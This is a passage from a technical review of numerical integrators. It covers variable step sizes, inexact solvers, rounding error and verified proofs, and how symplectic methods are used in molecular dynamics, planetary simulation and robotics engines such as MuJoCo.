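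Lee, Duncan and Levison's *Variable Timestep Integrators for Long-Term Orbital Integrations* measured how varying the step affects the energy error on an orbit of eccentricity 0.5. With Störmer–Verlet and 4,000 equal steps per orbit, the error did not drift. With about the same number of steps, but with step size proportional to r^(3/2), where r is the distance from the sun, the error started smaller but grew steadily. Hairer and Söderlind's *Explicit, Time Reversible, Adaptive Step Size Control* (2005) credits the discovery of this failure to Gladman, Duncan and Candy and to Calvo and Sanz-Serna's *The development of variable-step symplectic integrators, with application to the two-body problem* (1993). According to Hairer's *Variable time step integration with symplectic methods*, ordinary step control also makes errors in the angles grow with the square of time instead of in proportion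 to it.

Skeel and Gear (1992), in *Does variable step size ruin a symplectic integrator?*, proved that the simplest form of the symplectic property fails when the step varies. If h depends on the state y, the Jacobian of one step becomes

Φ′ + (∂Φ/∂h)(∇h)ᵀ.

In a system with one position and one momentum, the extra term multiplies areas by about 1 + dh/dt, where dh/dt is the rate at which the step size changes along the motion. Areas therefore grow when the steps lengthen and shrink when the steps shorten.

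One could instead treat the list of steps as fixed in advance and apply it to every nearby starting state. Each step would then be symplectic, but Lee and colleagues explain that the steps would conserve different modified Hamiltonians, so the drift would remain. Error-controlled contact stepping, as in CENIC, has no single modified Hamiltonian either.

### Ways to vary the step safely

A program can keep equal steps if it measures them on a different clock. Let τ be a rescaled time, with dt = ρ(q)dτ. Equal steps in τ then give short steps in t wherever ρ is small. Multiplying the equations of motion by ρ would generally spoil their Hamiltonian form, so Reich multiplies the energy function instead:

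E = ρ(q)[H(q, p) − H₀],

where H₀ is the energy at the start. Hamilton's equations for E contain an extra force, −(H − H₀)∇ρ. It is zero along the exact motion, but the program must keep it, because the integrator is not symplectic without it. A symplectic integrator with a fixed step in τ nearly conserves E, which starts at zero, so H stays close to H₀.

Reich applied this method to a chaotic variant of the planet problem, using symplectic Euler. That version is only first-order accurate, and the second-order version he describes requires solving an equation involving ρ. *Time-step adaptivity in variational integrators with application to contact problems* (Modin and Führer, 2006) uses similar transformations in variational integrators for connected bodies with contact. These integrators remain symplectic and conserve momentum.

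#### Choosing the same steps in both directions

Another repair makes the choice of step symmetric in time. Hut, Makino and McMillan proposed evaluating the step-size rule s at both ends of the step and taking the average:

h = [s(y₀) + s(y₁)]/2.

A simulation run backwards would then use the same steps. Lee and colleagues found that this usually made the energy drift negligible. But y₁ is unknown when the step begins, so the program must start from a guess and iterate, which can make an explicit method much slower.

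Symmetry also helps only the motion that determines the steps. Lee and colleagues simulated orbits of eccentricity 0.495 and 0.505 with steps chosen for an orbit of eccentricity 0.5, and the symmetric rule did not reduce the growth of the errors in those two orbits. The same situation arises when all the bodies in a simulation share one step, set by the closest pair.

Hairer and Söderlind avoid the iteration by updating the step density ρ, which here is large where the steps are short:

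ρ_next = ρ + εG(y) and h = ε/ρ_next.

The constant ε sets the overall accuracy. For a planet with unit mass, the method uses G = −(3/2) p·q/|q|², which is positive as the planet approaches the star and negative as it moves away. On an orbit of eccentricity 0.8, the energy error stayed bounded and the position error grew in proportion to time, as with fixed steps.

Hairer and Stoffer (1997) had explained why such rules work. A symmetric method with a reversible choice of step size formally follows the exact motion of a nearby time-reversible equation. Friction is not time-reversible, so this argument does not cover damped machines. Hairer and Söderlind's long-time theorem also requires regular motion whose frequencies avoid resonance, and their own planet test does not meet this condition.

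#### Fixed steps for separate parts of the force

According to *Time-symmetric integration in astrophysics*, both close and distant encounters matter because gravity has no natural length scale. Lee and colleagues handle the range of distances by splitting the force into layers. Each inner layer acts only within a certain radius and uses half the step length of the layer outside it.

Because every layer keeps a fixed step, the method as a whole has one modified Hamiltonian. The method's largest energy error was almost the same for two orbits whose closest approaches to the sun differed by a factor of 1,000. *Time-symmetric integration in astrophysics* (2017) calls the restriction to fixed steps severe for gravitational problems, which is why astronomers have put so much work into these repairs.

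#### Refining the steps where the energy balance fails

Sharma, Bartel and Schaller (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Time Adaptivity for Linear Port-Hamiltonian Differential-Algebraic Equations of Index 1*, accept an inexact energy balance but limit the error. Their program simulates the whole run, compares the change in stored energy over each interval with the energy supplied minus the energy lost, and adds up the squares of the differences. A second calculation, run backwards in time, estimates how much each interval contributes to the total error. The program then splits the intervals that contribute most and repeats the simulation.

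On a model of an electrical line with 100 segments, the method needed 206 intervals to bring the total below 0.01, while equal intervals needed 1,887. This 89 percent saving applies only to the final grid. The grid sizes that Sharma and colleagues list suggest that the program took about 20 rounds to reach that grid, and that those rounds together computed more intervals than the single run with equal intervals. The method also covers only linear systems and needs the whole run in advance, so a real-time simulator could not use it.

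### Solvers that stop early

An implicit method has its exact properties only if the program solves its equations exactly. Suppose a discrete gradient step stops with a small residual r:

y₁ = y₀ + hJ∇̄H + r.

Repeating the proof of energy conservation gives

H(y₁) − H(y₀) = ∇̄H·r.

The energy error per step is therefore at most the size of the residual times the size of the gradient. With a gradient of size 1 and 1,000 steps per second, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ allows the energy to drift by up to 3.6 units over a simulated hour, and a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ allows up to 0.00036. *Performance Assessment of Energy-preserving, Adaptive Time-step Variational Integrators* (2021) also reports that a tighter residual tolerance and more digits of precision both reduced the energy error in methods that solve for the step size as well as the motion.

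The drift comes close to its limit only if the residuals keep changing the energy in the same direction, which they often do. The implicit midpoint rule conserves a spring's energy exactly if its equations are solved exactly. The table shows what happens if the program instead runs a fixed number of fixed-point iterations from the old state, with h = 0.1 on the unit spring.

| Iterations per step | Relative energy change per step, leading term | Energy after 1,000 steps |
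|---|---|---|
| 1 | +h² | × 21,000 |
| 2 | +h⁴/4 | × 1.025 |
| 3 | −h⁴/4 | × 0.975 |
| 4 | −h⁶/16 | × 0.99994 |
| 5 | +h⁶/16 | × 1.00006 |

A single iteration is explicit Euler. Further iterations reduce the drift quickly here because each one multiplies the remaining error by hω/2, or 0.05. For a spring with ten times the frequency, that factor is 0.5, and above hω = 2 the iteration diverges. Using a fixed number of iterations makes the computing time predictable, which matters in real-time simulation, but it leaves the largest errors in the stiffest parts of a machine. If the program instead iterates until the error is within a tolerance, it takes longer on difficult steps.

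A better first guess also helps. A warm start bases this guess on the previous step, for example by assuming that the state will change by the same amount again. With that guess, one iteration per step raises the spring's energy by about 5 percent over 1,000 steps, instead of by a factor of 21,000.

However, the new state then depends on the two previous states, so the step is no longer the map from one state to the next that the symplectic theorems require. The guess is also poor just after an impact, because the motion has changed abruptly. If the program solves the equations fully, the guess affects only the computing time, unless the equations have several solutions, in which case it can also determine which one the program finds.

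### Rounding as a random walk or a steady drift

Computers usually store numbers in double precision, with about 16 significant digits, or in single precision, with about 7. If rounding errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel, and their sum after n steps is typically proportional to √n. Astronomers call this Brouwer's law. If the errors share a bias, their sum is proportional to n, which makes it a thousand times larger after a million steps.

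In *Achieving Brouwer's law with implicit Runge–Kutta methods* (2007), Hairer, McLachlan and Razakarivony found such a bias in a symplectic Gauss method of order 8. They simulated a standard chaotic system in double precision, with steps so short that rounding caused nearly all the energy error. An explicit method built from Störmer–Verlet steps followed Brouwer's law throughout. The Gauss method followed it until about t = 10,000, after which a steady drift dominated the error. The energy drifted by about 0.0003 of its last binary digit per step.

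They traced it to two causes. Fixed-point iteration leaves an error that lies mostly in one direction, even with a tolerance near the limit of double precision. Rounding the method's coefficients also leaves it not quite symplectic. The explicit method has neither problem, because it solves no equations and stays symplectic when its coefficients change slightly.

The fix was to keep iterating until the changes reached zero or stopped shrinking, and to store the missing digits of each coefficient separately. Correcting the coefficients helped more, but the error followed Brouwer's law again only with both changes. The iteration still did not settle completely in 0.4 percent of steps, but this did no harm because the leftover errors had no consistent direction. In 1,000 runs from slightly different starting states, the final energy errors followed a normal distribution centred near zero.

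Brouwer's law also requires the motion to stay in a bounded region. If a whole planetary system drifts away from the origin, its coordinates become larger and so do their rounding errors. The energy error then grows in proportion to t^(3/2). Removing the system's total momentum at the start prevents the drift.

#### Small movements and large coordinates

Graphics processors usually calculate much faster in single precision than in double, so simulators that run on them often use single precision. This can cause a large bias when a program adds a small movement to a large coordinate. For example, a body 100 m from the origin that moves at 0.01 m/s should advance 10 micrometres in each 0.001 s step, but neighbouring single-precision coordinates near 100 m are 7.6 micrometres apart. The program rounds every movement down to 7.6 micrometres, so the body travels 24 percent too slowly. At 1,000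 m from the origin, the same body does not move at all.

Compensated summation fixes this by saving the part of each movement that rounding removes and adding it to the next one. If e is the saved part, one update is

a = hv + e, q_new = q + a and e_new = a − (q_new − q).

The program must evaluate the last expression as written, because a compiler that simplified it algebraically would reduce it to zero. The body now moves by 7.6 micrometres in some steps and 15.3 in others, but its average speed is correct. Hairer and colleagues used compensated summation in all their tests, where it reduced the rounding error of each update by a factor of about h.

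The way a program calculates forces also affects the precision of its results. *Differentiate Everything with a Reversible Embeded Domain-Specific Language* (2020) includes a simulation of the planets with Störmer–Verlet in both precisions. The results became much less precise when the program let rounding errors accumulate in the accelerations.

#### Integer schemes that run exactly backwards

Störmer–Verlet is time-reversible in exact arithmetic, but floating-point addition cannot always be undone. In single precision, adding 1 to 10⁻⁸ and then subtracting 1 gives 0. A simulation that runs forwards and then backwards therefore does not return exactly to its starting state, and in a chaotic system it may end far from it.

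In 1993, Levesque and Verlet avoided this by storing positions as integers, which amounts to placing the particles on a very fine grid. For a particle of mass m under a force F, their scheme has the form

q_next = 2q − q_previous + round(h²F(q)/m),

with q and the rounded term in grid units. Integer addition and subtraction are exact, as long as the numbers stay within range. Exchanging q_next and q_previous leaves the formula unchanged, so the same rule recovers every earlier state, bit for bit. The rounding inside the force calculation does no harm, provided the program gets the same result in both directions. On a graphics processor this takes care, because adding the same forces in a different order can change the last digit.

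JANUS, which Rein and Tamayo published in 2018, extends the idea to planetary systems and to methods of up to tenth order. It computes the forces in floating-point arithmetic and stores the state as integers.

Exact reversibility prevents different states from merging, so it rules out numerical damping that would draw many states towards the same resting point. Rounding to the grid still disturbs the motion, so an exactly reversible trajectory can be inaccurate. The method does not extend directly to friction. If a program multiplies an integer momentum by 0.99 and rounds, some different momenta become equal, and running the program backwards cannot recover the original values.

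### What computers have checked

A pen-and-paper proof about an integrator may contain an error, and it does not rule out mistakes in the code. Proof assistants, programs such as Coq and Isabelle/HOL, check every step of a formal proof. To cover a working simulator, the proof has to connect the exact equation of motion, the method in real numbers, the method in floating-point numbers and the code.

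Kellison and Appel (2022), in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, did this in Coq for a short C program. It applies Störmer–Verlet to the unit spring in single precision, with 1,000 steps of h = 1/32, starting from rest at q = 1. They proved a separate result at each level:

- In real numbers, the method's final state is within 0.0306 of the exact solution.
- In single precision, each step adds a rounding error of at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. After 1,000 steps, the result differs from the real-number method by at most 0.00014.
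- The C function performs exactly the operations of the single-precision method, so its result is within 0.0308 of the exact solution.

The last result is about C source code and relies on a formal definition of the language. Extending it to the compiled program requires a compiler that preserves the meaning of the source, such as CompCert, which has its own machine-checked proof.

The proved bound is more than 20 times larger than necessary. The method runs slightly fast, and after 1,000 steps this timing error alone puts it about 0.0013 from the exact solution. If the rounding bound per step stayed the same, shortening the steps would tighten the total bound only down to a step size of about 0.004. Below that, the rounding from the extra steps needed to cover the same time would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

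Kellison and Appel also did not use the method's conserved quantity. They proved that one step can enlarge the state by a factor of at most 1.0000038 and multiplied this bound across steps, which limits growth to a factor of 1.0038 after 1,000 steps but about 45 after a million. In exact arithmetic, the conserved quantity p² + (1 − h²/4)q² limits growth to a factor of 1.00013 for any number of steps. A machine-checked proof based on it would support the claim that matters most for long simulations, that the energy does not drift.

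In earlier work on a more complicated system, *Trusting Computations*, Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012) verified a C program for the one-dimensional wave equation, which describes a vibrating string. The program's central-difference formula is Störmer–Verlet in time, applied to many connected points. They proved that the scheme converges to the exact solution in real-number arithmetic, bounded the rounding error and connected both results to the program. Kellison and Appel point out that Frama-C, one of the tools in that work, has not itself been proved correct against a formal definition of C.

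Immler and Hölzl did more general work in *Numerical Analysis of Ordinary Differential Equations in Isabelle/HOL*. They proved that a broad class of differential equations has unique solutions, analysed the errors of one-step methods and wrote an executable version of explicit Euler.

| Work | Real-number method | Floating-point method | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellison and Appel | error at most 0.0306 | at most 0.00014 more | C source matches the floating-point method |
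| Boldo and colleagues | converges to the exact solution | rounding error bounded | C source verified, partly with unverified tools |
| Immler and Hölzl | error bounds for one-step methods | rounding treated as a further small disturbance | executable Euler specification, no C program |

Newer work has made parts of such proofs easier. Appel and Kellison (2024) describe VCFloat2, a tool that automates much of the rounding analysis and produces proofs that Coq can combine with results about the program. A project poster by Appel (2024) also lists a machine-checked proof of correctness, accuracy and convergence for the Jacobi method, an iterative way to solve linear equations. Implicit integrators need verified solvers of this kind, because a proof that assumes an exact solution does not cover a program whose solver stops early.

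## Use in molecular dynamics and planetary simulation

Chemists and astronomers have adopted symplectic integrators more fully than anyone else because their simulations run for millions or billions of steps. Molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of atoms in liquids, crystals and proteins, relies mostly on the Störmer–Verlet method. Astronomers often use a splitting method that treats the sun's pull separately from the much weaker pulls between planets.

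### Verlet's method and correct averages

In 1967 Loup Verlet used the position-only form of Störmer–Verlet to simulate a simple liquid of 864 atoms. Hairer and colleagues call Störmer–Verlet by far the most widely used integrator in molecular dynamics. Verlet later found the same formula in astronomical tables that Delambre calculated in 1792. Among major software packages, GROMACS by default uses the leapfrog form, which records velocities half a step away from positions, while LAMMPS and NAMD use the velocity form.

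The usual time step is about one femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating a microsecond takes a billion steps. Atoms in a liquid move chaotically, so the computed paths soon separate from the true ones. But chemists mostly want averages, such as pressure or the rate of diffusion, and many paths with the same energy give the same averages. A symplectic integrator keeps the modified energy nearly constant, so its averages are slightly wrong but do not drift.

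We can calculate the error for a single bond, treated as a spring. In the exact motion, its average kinetic and potential energies are equal. With Störmer–Verlet, the average kinetic energy is 1 − (hω)²/4 times the average potential energy. For a bond between oxygen and hydrogen, which vibrates about once every 9 femtoseconds, the kinetic average is 3 percent below the potential average at a step of 0.5 femtoseconds and 12 percent below it at 1 femtosecond.

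### The femtosecond limit

The same bond limits the step size, since Störmer–Verlet's stability limit of hω = 2 corresponds to a step of 2.9 femtoseconds. Fixing the bond lengths with SHAKE or RATTLE removes these vibrations and allows steps of about 2 femtoseconds with good accuracy. Making the hydrogen atoms heavier also helps, because it slows the vibrations.

*NEMORA* (2026) shows the expected effect of step size in a simulation of 128 water molecules with doubled hydrogen masses. Between 0.5 and 2 femtoseconds, the energy fluctuation grew almost exactly as the square of the step. At 0.25 femtoseconds, it approached a floor of about 0.002 millielectronvolts per atom, consistent with single-precision rounding.

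#### Multiple time stepping and resonance

The forces that limit the time step come from bonds between neighbouring atoms and take little work to compute. Most of the computing time goes into forces between distant atoms, which change slowly. In 1992 Tuckerman and colleagues published a method that computes the slow forces less often than the fast ones. It applies half of the velocity change due to the slow forces, takes several short Störmer–Verlet steps with the fast forces alone, and then applies the other half. Like other splitting methods, it is symplectic.

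However, the slow kicks can resonate with the bond vibrations. Suppose a bond has angular frequency ω, the program follows its vibration exactly, and a slow force adds 1 percent to its stiffness. If the slow force acts once every H, the motion is unstable when

|2 cos(ωH) − 0.01 ωH sin(ωH)| > 2.

The instability first appears when H is between 99 and 100 percent of half the vibration period. The kicks then arrive in time with the vibration, and the energy can grow by about 3 percent per long step. Shortening the inner steps does not help, because this growth occurs even when they are exact. For the 9-femtosecond bond, the resonance lies just below 4.5 femtoseconds. A molecule has many vibrations, each with its own unstable ranges, so it is safest to keep H below half the shortest period.

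Ripken, Plainer and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Hamiltonian Flow Maps* that standard simulations often need extra stabilization for time steps longer than 4 femtoseconds, and that steps of about 6 femtoseconds are achievable in principle.

#### What a thermostat changes

Many simulations represent a sample held at a constant temperature instead of an isolated one, so a thermostat adds or removes energy. A Langevin thermostat applies friction and random kicks to each atom, while a global thermostat rescales all the velocities together.

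When a simulation uses a thermostat, the total energy should fluctuate, so it is no longer a direct measure of integration error. Programs instead track the total energy minus the heat the thermostat has supplied. A thermostat can compensate for a small energy drift, but stronger coupling to the thermostat disturbs the motion more.

### Forces that do not come from an energy

Many chemists now use machine-learned models that estimate the forces between atoms much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation. Some models predict the potential energy, which the program differentiates to obtain the forces. Others predict the forces directly, which avoids the differentiation but does not guarantee that the forces are the gradient of any energy.

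A small example shows the consequence. A unit mass moves in a plane under the force

F = (−x − εy, −y + εx).

The ε terms push the mass anticlockwise and increase its energy by a fraction 2πε on each anticlockwise turn. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.63 percent per turn, and after 1,000 turns the energy has grown by a factor of 535. The exact motion gains this energy too, so a better integrator or a smaller step cannot prevent it. Störmer–Verlet is also not symplectic here, because the proof requires the matrix of force derivatives to be symmetric, and this one is not.

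In *The dark side of the forces* (2024), Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti measured how asymmetric that matrix is, on a scale from 0 for forces that come from an energy to 1 for forces with no component that comes from an energy. The small example scores 0.001. A direct-force model they trained on water scored 0.004, and the general-purpose model ORB-v2 scored 0.015. In a simulation of isolated water, the water-trained model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond, and ORB-v2 heated it about ten times as fast. At the slower rate, water at 300 kelvin would reach 600 kelvin in 43 picoseconds.

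Thermostats only partly solved the problem. The table shows how far the temperatures were from the 300-kelvin target. The times show how quickly each thermostat acts, and shorter times mean stronger control.

| Forces | Thermostat | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, trained on water | Langevin, 1,000 fs | +12.8 K | +11.2 K | +16.2 K |
| Direct, trained on water | Langevin, 10 fs | +0.1 K | 0.0 K | +0.2 K |
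| Direct, trained on water | global, 10 fs | +0.3 K | −4.4 K | +9.9 K |
| ORB-v2 | global, 10 fs | +1.0 K | +36.2 K | −70 K |
| Direct, corrected every 8 steps | global, 10 fs | 0.0 K | −0.1 K | +0.1 K |

The strong Langevin thermostat corrected the temperature but slowed diffusion by a factor of about 5. The global thermostat barely affected the dynamics, but it left hydrogen and oxygen at different temperatures, even though their average looked right.

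The last row uses multiple time stepping. The program takes most steps with direct forces and corrects them every eighth step with forces derived from an energy. Bigi and colleagues found that this took about 20 percent more computing time than direct forces alone and gave results essentially indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-based simulation. Direct forces can also speed up training. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) first trains a model to predict forces directly, then fine-tunes it to derive them from an energy.

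#### Why a reversibility test misses the problem

In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) tested 64 pretrained models for properties that any true potential energy must have. Two versions of ORB-v3 share the same underlying network, but one predicts forces directly and the other computes them by differentiating an energy. On a test of whether the force matches the slope of the energy, where 1 is perfect, the direct version scored 0.21 and the other scored 0.82.

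The direct-force models did much better on a test that runs a simulation forwards, reverses the velocities and checks whether the atoms return to their starting positions. Störmer–Verlet passes this test with any force that depends only on position, so a simulation can be reversible and still heat up. In the small example, reversing the velocity makes the mass go clockwise, so it loses the energy it gained and returns to its start.

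Approximating a good force model can also cause heating. In *Preserving Continuous Symmetry in Discrete Spaces* (2026), simply reducing a model to 8-bit numbers made a simulation with a 0.5-femtosecond step blow up within 100 picoseconds.

### Learning the whole step

Some researchers train a model to predict where the atoms will be after a much longer step. *FlashMD* (Bigi, Kristiadi and Chong, 2025) used steps 10 to 100 times longer than usual. But a model that predicts the new positions and momenta directly is generally not symplectic, so the energy of the simulated system can drift.

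Bigi, Spies and Ceriotti (2025), in *Learning the action for long-time-step simulations of molecular dynamics*, instead trained a network to compute a single number S from the averages q̄ and p̄ of the old and new states. The step is

q₁ − q₀ = ∂S/∂p̄ and p₁ − p₀ = −∂S/∂q̄.

As with a discrete Lagrangian, any smooth S gives a symplectic step, as long as the program solves these equations. If S = hH, the step is the implicit midpoint rule. The program starts from a direct prediction and improves it by iteration.

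The water simulation used a step of 2 femtoseconds, eight times the reference step but still below Störmer–Verlet's stability limit. Direct prediction gave oxygen and hydrogen different temperatures, and the iterations gradually removed the difference. The simulation of an alloy of germanium and tellurium used a step of 30 femtoseconds instead of 4. The two elements' temperatures differed by less than 20 degrees with direct prediction, and 16 iterations removed the difference. Each iteration adds computing time, which offsets part of the gain from the longer step.

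Ripken and colleagues trained their model on separate snapshots of molecules, so they did not need to simulate trajectories first. It took steps of 9 femtoseconds on four small organic molecules, compared with 0.5 for Störmer–Verlet. Errors in the distribution of distances between atoms were 47 to 66 percent larger. Their map is only approximately symplectic, so the program can adjust the momenta after each step to restore the total energy and angular momentum. The adjustment does not correct other errors, and some long runs of a small peptide with steps of around 10 femtoseconds became unstable.

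*Learning Hamiltonian Flow Maps from Numerical-Scheme Residuals for Long-Time Multiscale Simulation* (2025) compared a symplectic network with an ordinary network of the same size. The symplectic network had a smaller energy error over a long run, but the ordinary one stayed closer to the true trajectory.

*Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems* (Offen and Ober-Blöbaum, 2021) presents a method that uses a standard symplectic integrator with a learned, altered energy function. The integrator's error cancels the alteration, which allows large steps without the usual loss of accuracy.

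### The Wisdom–Holman method

A planet's orbit around the sun is nearly the ellipse that it would follow if the other planets did not exist. In 1991 Wisdom and Holman, and independently Kinoshita and colleagues, built a symplectic integrator on this fact. They split the energy into

H = Σ(pᵢ²/2mᵢ − GmᵢMᵢ/rᵢ) + H_int.

Here rᵢ is planet i's distance from the centre of mass of the sun and the planets inside its orbit, Mᵢ is the total mass of those bodies and planet i, and mᵢ is the planet's mass with a small correction. The sum describes independent elliptical (Kepler) orbits, and H_int accounts for the remaining gravitational interactions.

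One step of the Wisdom–Holman method moves each planet along its Kepler orbit for half the step, applies a kick from the planets' pulls on one another, and then moves each planet along its new Kepler orbit for the other half. Störmer–Verlet moves the planets in straight lines between kicks, so it approximates the sun's pull as well. The Wisdom–Holman method follows a single planet exactly at any step size. With several planets, its error is proportional to their pulls on one another, which for Jupiter is about a thousandth of the sun's pull.

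A symplectic corrector reduces the error further by changing variables at the start of the run and converting back for output, much as a change of variables turned symplectic Euler's ellipse into a circle. Rein and Tamayo (2015) tested the method in *WHFast* on the four giant planets with a step of 1.5 days. The relative energy error was about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ without correctors and 10⁻¹⁴ with them. Biased rounding errors caused a steady drift in older programs, but their version removed this bias.

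The time step has to be short enough for the fastest planet. Rein and Tamayo recommend more than 20 steps per orbit, which for Mercury means a step of about 4 days.

#### Billion-year simulations

Wisdom and Holman used their method to simulate the outer planets for about a billion years. *Surfing on the Edge* (2007) reports simulations of the sun and the giant planets over 200 million years. The Wisdom–Holman method with an 8-day step was the fastest of the tested options that converged fully. With a 4-day step, the run took 51 hours on a desktop processor.

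If the system is chaotic and small errors grow by a factor of e every 10 million years, they grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ in a billion years, so the planets' computed final positions are unreliable. Astronomers can still ask whether the orbits remain stable, but the answer may also depend on the starting data. *Surfing on the Edge* describes earlier work in which moving Uranus's starting orbit by a few hundredths of the Earth–sun distance changed the motion from chaotic to regular.

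#### Close encounters

The method works poorly when two bodies come close together, because their pull on each other is no longer small. Jupiter pulls on a comet more strongly than the sun does when the comet's distance from Jupiter is less than about 3 percent of Jupiter's distance from the sun. A time step suited to the orbits may then be far too long for the encounter, and simply shortening it during the encounter can cause energy drift.

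Hybrid methods calculate close encounters separately with a more accurate integrator. *QYMSYM* (2010) uses such a method on graphics processors. In a test of the outer planets over 300,000 years, its energy error was a few times larger than that of an earlier program, and the developers could not find the cause.

### A very accurate alternative

Rein and Spiegel (2014) introduced IAS15, a 15th-order integrator that is not symplectic. It calculates the forces at eight moments in each step and usually needs about two rounds of corrections. It automatically shortens its steps during close encounters.

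Its energy error should drift, but too slowly to matter. Rein and Spiegel aimed for an error of about 10⁻²⁸ per step. A billion orbits at 100 steps per orbit take 10¹¹ steps, so even if all the errors had the same sign, they would add up to only 10⁻¹⁷, below the smallest relative change that double precision can represent. Rounding errors therefore exceed the method's own error. In simulations of the outer planets over a billion Jupiter orbits, or 12 billion years, the energy error grew like a random walk, with no detectable steady drift.

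In a shorter test, IAS15 was faster than the Wisdom–Holman method when the required energy error was 10⁻⁶ or less, and faster than a version of that method with correctors at 10⁻⁸ or less. Rein and Spiegel simulated 100 comets crossing Jupiter's orbit, with many close encounters. The comets' equivalent of energy stayed constant to within 10⁻¹⁴. Unlike a standard symplectic method, IAS15 can include drag and radiation forces without special treatment.

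Those comparisons predate WHFast, which removed the rounding bias that had limited the Wisdom–Holman programs. For nearly elliptical orbits at moderate accuracy, the Wisdom–Holman method is still faster. IAS15 is the safer choice for close encounters or systems with no single dominant body, such as double stars.

Some simpler non-symplectic methods also avoid drift. In *Symmetric multistep methods over long times*, Hairer and Lubich (2004) simulated a planet for 100,000 orbits using three eighth-order methods that calculate each position from several earlier ones. One kept the energy error bounded, one drifted steadily and the third blew up. Both the first and third methods treat past and future symmetrically, but small step-to-step oscillations can grow only in the third.

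### Conditions that robots do not meet

The forces in these simulations are smooth, but a robot's foot meets the ground abruptly, so the argument that the integrator conserves an energy close to the true one no longer holds. Abrupt contact also makes IAS15 less accurate, because a 15th-order method relies on the force having many derivatives. Shortening the steps around each contact would help, but a walking robot makes and breaks contact constantly.

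Planets have no motors, and in molecular dynamics a thermostat is usually the only outside source of energy. A robot's controller, however, calculates motor forces from measured positions and velocities, and these forces need not derive from an energy function. For example, the knee torque may depend more strongly on the hip angle than the hip torque does on the knee angle. The matrix of force derivatives is then asymmetric, as in a direct-force model, and the robot can gain energy by repeating a motion even if the integrator is exact. The motors supply this energy, as they do with the controller that holds its command, so it is not a simulation error.

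Robot simulations also need far fewer time steps. Ten seconds of walking at 1,000 time steps per second takes 10,000, while a nanosecond of molecular dynamics at 0.5 femtoseconds per step takes 2 million. A steady energy gain of one part in 10⁸ per time step would add only 0.01 percent to the walking robot's energy, although it would ruin a billion-orbit simulation. The robot's designer usually needs to know whether the robot will fall on a particular stride, which can't be determined from correct long-run averages.

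## Integrators in robotics simulators and what they cost

Most robotics simulators use some form of semi-implicit Euler, often treating a few stiff or damping forces implicitly. Of the engines in the table below, only Dojo, a research engine, uses a variational integrator.

### What each engine does by default

| Engine | Default integrator | Contact model | Gyroscopic torque on free bodies | Energy behaviour |
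|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | semi-implicit Euler, implicit joint damping | soft, solved by convex optimization | explicit by default, implicit in most other options | no guarantee; RK4 recommended for conservation |
| Bullet | semi-implicit Euler | hard or soft | implicit | no guarantee |
| PhysX, Isaac Sim | explicit | impulses, or an implicit spring and damper | off unless the user enables it | no guarantee |
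| DART | semi-implicit Euler | hard, complementarity | explicit | no guarantee |
| Brax (2022) | explicit | soft | — | no guarantee |
| Newton, MuJoCo solver | set by MuJoCo's options | MuJoCo's | MuJoCo's | as in MuJoCo |
| Dojo | variational | hard, complementarity | variational | bounded energy error and exact momentum without contact |

In April 2026, MuJoCo's *XML Reference* listed Euler with a 2-millisecond step as the default. The developers now recommend implicitfast instead, and they announced in March 2023 that it would eventually become the default.

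Published sources sometimes disagree about which integrators the other engines use. Howell and colleagues list implicit Euler for Bullet and DART, but DART's own documentation describes semi-implicit Euler, and *SimBenchmark* lists semi-implicit Euler for both engines. Howell and colleagues label PhysX and Brax "explicit", which may include semi-implicit Euler, since it also requires no equation solving. In *Damping of a Revolute Joint*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a PhysX user asked which integrator the engine used after finding only the names of its constraint solvers in the documentation. The user had needed a step of 0.0001 seconds to match a Matlab simulation of a joint whose target angle jumped suddenly.

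NVIDIA's PhysX engine runs inside the company's robotics simulator, Isaac Sim. According to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*, users can leave gyroscopic forces off to improve speed and stability, and switch them on for flywheels or bodies that flip in the air. Newton is a newer engine for graphics processors, and its *MuJoCo Integration* describes a solver that passes each step to MuJoCo. Brax was also built for graphics processors, but a personal web page, *diff-sim benchmark*, describes it as deprecated.

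### MuJoCo's five integrators

Three of MuJoCo's options share one formula for the new velocity:

v_new = v + h(M + hD)⁻¹Ma.

Here M is the mass matrix, a is the acceleration calculated from the present state, and D describes how forces change with velocity. If D is zero, this is semi-implicit Euler. For a mass m slowed by a damper of strength c, D equals c and the formula gives v_new = v/(1 + hc/m), so the damper can never reverse the motion, whatever the step size. The options differ in which forces they include in D:

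- **Euler** includes only joint damping.
- **implicitfast** includes most velocity-dependent forces but leaves out the Coriolis and centripetal forces between linked bodies. This keeps the matrix symmetric and quicker to factorize.
- **implicit** includes those forces as well.

The fourth option, RK4 (the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method), evaluates the dynamics four times per step, and the integration itself doesn't require solving any equations.

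The fifth option, discrete, appeared in September 2026 and is still under development. According to MuJoCo's documentation, it replaces M with M + hD + h²K, where K is the stiffness of springs, position-controlled motors and deformable objects. It solves for contact forces using the same matrix, so springs and contacts remain stable at time steps too large for the other options. If a contact is too stiff for the step size, the program substitutes the stiffest spring that gives no rebound.

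This stability comes with extra damping. On an undamped joint spring with constant inertia, the discrete option is exactly implicit Euler. With a 2-millisecond step, such a joint oscillating eight times a second loses 47 percent of its energy in each oscillation, although the documentation describes the option as slightly more damped than implicitfast at ordinary step sizes.

#### Why one pendulum diverges

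The complicated pendulum diverges under MuJoCo's Euler and implicitfast options, loses energy under implicit, and conserves energy well under RK4. A single joint is enough to show how this can happen.

The crank from the section on symplectic methods, with inertia m(q) = 2 + cos q, gained 0.25 percent of its energy per swing at h = 0.01. Its changing inertia produces a velocity-dependent force of −½m′(q)v². Euler and implicitfast both leave this force out of D, so they give the same gain.

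The implicit option sets D = m′v. Expanding its formula in powers of h gives an extra velocity change of −h²(m′v/m)a per step. Over a full swing, this term changes the energy by +(h/3)∮m″v⁴dt, twice Euler's drift and opposite in sign. The crank therefore loses 0.25 percent of its energy per swing.

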